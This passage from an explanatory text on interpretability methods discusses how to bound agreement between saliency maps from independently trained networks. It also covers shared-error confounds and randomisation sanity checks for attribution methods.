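The figure of 0.57 applies only to this pair of networks. Another pair, trained in the same way on other samples, might agree much less. A claim about the training method needs many independent pairs, and each pair counts as one observation however many inputs the analyst tests it on. With five pairs, the margin is √(ln(20)/10) = 0.55. If their average agreement is 0.61, the bound guarantees only that the method's average agreement is at least 0.06. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes 150 pairs, which means training 300 networks.

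Independent pairs also need separate training data. If ten networks split 50,000 images, each gets 5,000, and the result applies to networks trained on 5,000 images. Comparing all 45 pairs among the ten networks makes the estimate less variable, but Hoeffding's inequality gives no better guarantee than it does for five independent pairs.

The margin is so wide because the inequality must hold even for a method whose pairs sometimes agree perfectly and sometimes not at all. Suppose the five pairs have averages of 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.64. If such averages roughly follow a normal distribution, the usual t-interval gives a lower limit of 0.59 for the method's average. Without this assumption, an analyst can use the lowest of the five values. If only 55% of all pairs reached 0.58, all five would do so about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So with 95% confidence, at least 55% of pairs reach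 0.58, and the method's average is at least 0.32 (0.55 × 0.58). That is much better than 0.06, but still far below the five pairs' average of 0.61.

Similar reasoning works for a single image. If 20 networks, each trained on its own sample, all highlight the same region of the image, then with 95% confidence at least 86% of such networks would highlight it. This may be the closest an analyst can get to a guarantee for one explanation. The analyst must decide beforehand which region to check and what counts as highlighting it, and the 20 samples must not overlap. If all 20 networks are trained on the same data, the 86% accounts only for variation from the random choices in training.

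### What agreement leaves open

An average is weak evidence about any one map, since the average agreement can be 0.57 even if the two maps have nothing in common for 43% of inputs. The analyst can check for this by counting the inputs with low agreement. If 80 of the 1,000 inputs have an agreement below 0.3, then with 95% confidence at most 12% of all inputs do. But when the two maps differ, the analyst can't tell from the count which of them is right, or whether either is.

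Two networks can also agree because they share an error. Suppose a hospital scans its sickest patients with a portable scanner that prints a mark in the corner of every image. Both halves of the data contain the mark, so both networks learn to rely on it, and both maps highlight the corner. The maps describe the networks correctly, but a researcher would be wrong to take them as evidence about the disease. Neither more images from the same hospital nor more pairs of networks would help.

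*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- The estimate varies between samples, training runs or settings.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen form fits the network badly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The quantity that researchers measured isn't the one their claim is about.

Retraining on new samples measures the first kind of failure but can miss the third, because training may produce the same arbitrary explanation every time. This happened with the bank's classifier when every run started from zero weights. The hospital example is a failure of the fourth kind, because the maps measure what the networks use, while the claim is about the disease.

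Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the 1,000 test inputs. Göring and colleagues bound the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier built on DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, at 23.1% on ImageNet. The error rate is 37.5% on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs with the same classes. Part of the increase probably comes from ImageNet-V2's smaller size, which leaves fewer labelled images to compare with. Göring and colleagues computed a new bound of 43.0% from ImageNet-V2's own labelled images. An analyst who expects the data to shift would likewise have to measure agreement again on the new inputs.

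### Randomisation tests

High agreement may not depend on what the networks have learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using any network. That output looks a lot like some saliency maps, but agreement between any two networks would be perfect because it is the same for both.

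"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two tests. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the top layer down, and compares the resulting saliency maps with the originals. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps hardly change, they can't help people debug the network or learn how images relate to labels.

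The simple gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it sends the gradient back through each ReLU, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. With several blocks of layers randomised, a bird was still recognisable in the map and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues therefore warn against judging maps by eye.

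An analyst can apply the same idea to the agreement calculation by also comparing two untrained networks of the same design on the same 1,000 inputs. Suppose the untrained pair's maps agree at 0.20 and the trained pair's at 0.61, a difference of 0.41. A difference between two agreements can lie between −1 and 1, so the margin is 0.077, and the trained pair's agreement is higher by at least 0.33. If the untrained networks agree at 0.55 instead, the difference is 0.06, which is less than the margin. The agreement between the trained networks might come entirely from the images and the design of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparisons with randomised networks for all kinds of explanation. Its title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's own example, a probe predicted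 the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a language model with random weights.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure random noise get nearly the best possible score on the weight test, because two independent noise patterns have almost no structure in common. The test therefore favours noisy methods such as the simple gradient.

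The weight test can also penalise accurate maps. When only the top layers are randomised, the lower layers work as before. If they don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should ignore the grass both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, randomising a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, because connections that skip the layer carry much of the signal. Guided backpropagation did badly on the weight test. But it clearly beat the simple gradient and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image to check whether the highly scored parts mattered most. They also cite studies in which the same method passes or fails depending on the task, the network, or whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores.

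Binder and colleagues conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods, though they don't dispute that a good map should depend on the weights. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, and advises several random runs in case two maps are similar by chance. Given Binder and colleagues' argument about the lower layers, "necessary" seems too strong when only some layers are randomised. It makes more sense to randomise every layer and use the test only to reject methods whose maps barely change.

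### Choosing a guarantee

Which of these checks matters depends on what the explanation is for. Ye and Farnia distinguish debugging a network from learning about the world, and auditing a deployed system has its own requirements.

| Purpose | Relevant guarantee | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging one network | High fidelity to that network, measured with fresh queries, and a map that changes when all the weights are random | Another network may behave differently |
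| Learning about the world | High agreement between networks trained on separate samples, well above that of untrained networks | The networks may share an error, so the finding needs a test on independent evidence |
| Auditing a deployed system | High fidelity on inputs like those the system receives, measured with queries the auditor chooses | The result lapses when the system or its inputs change |
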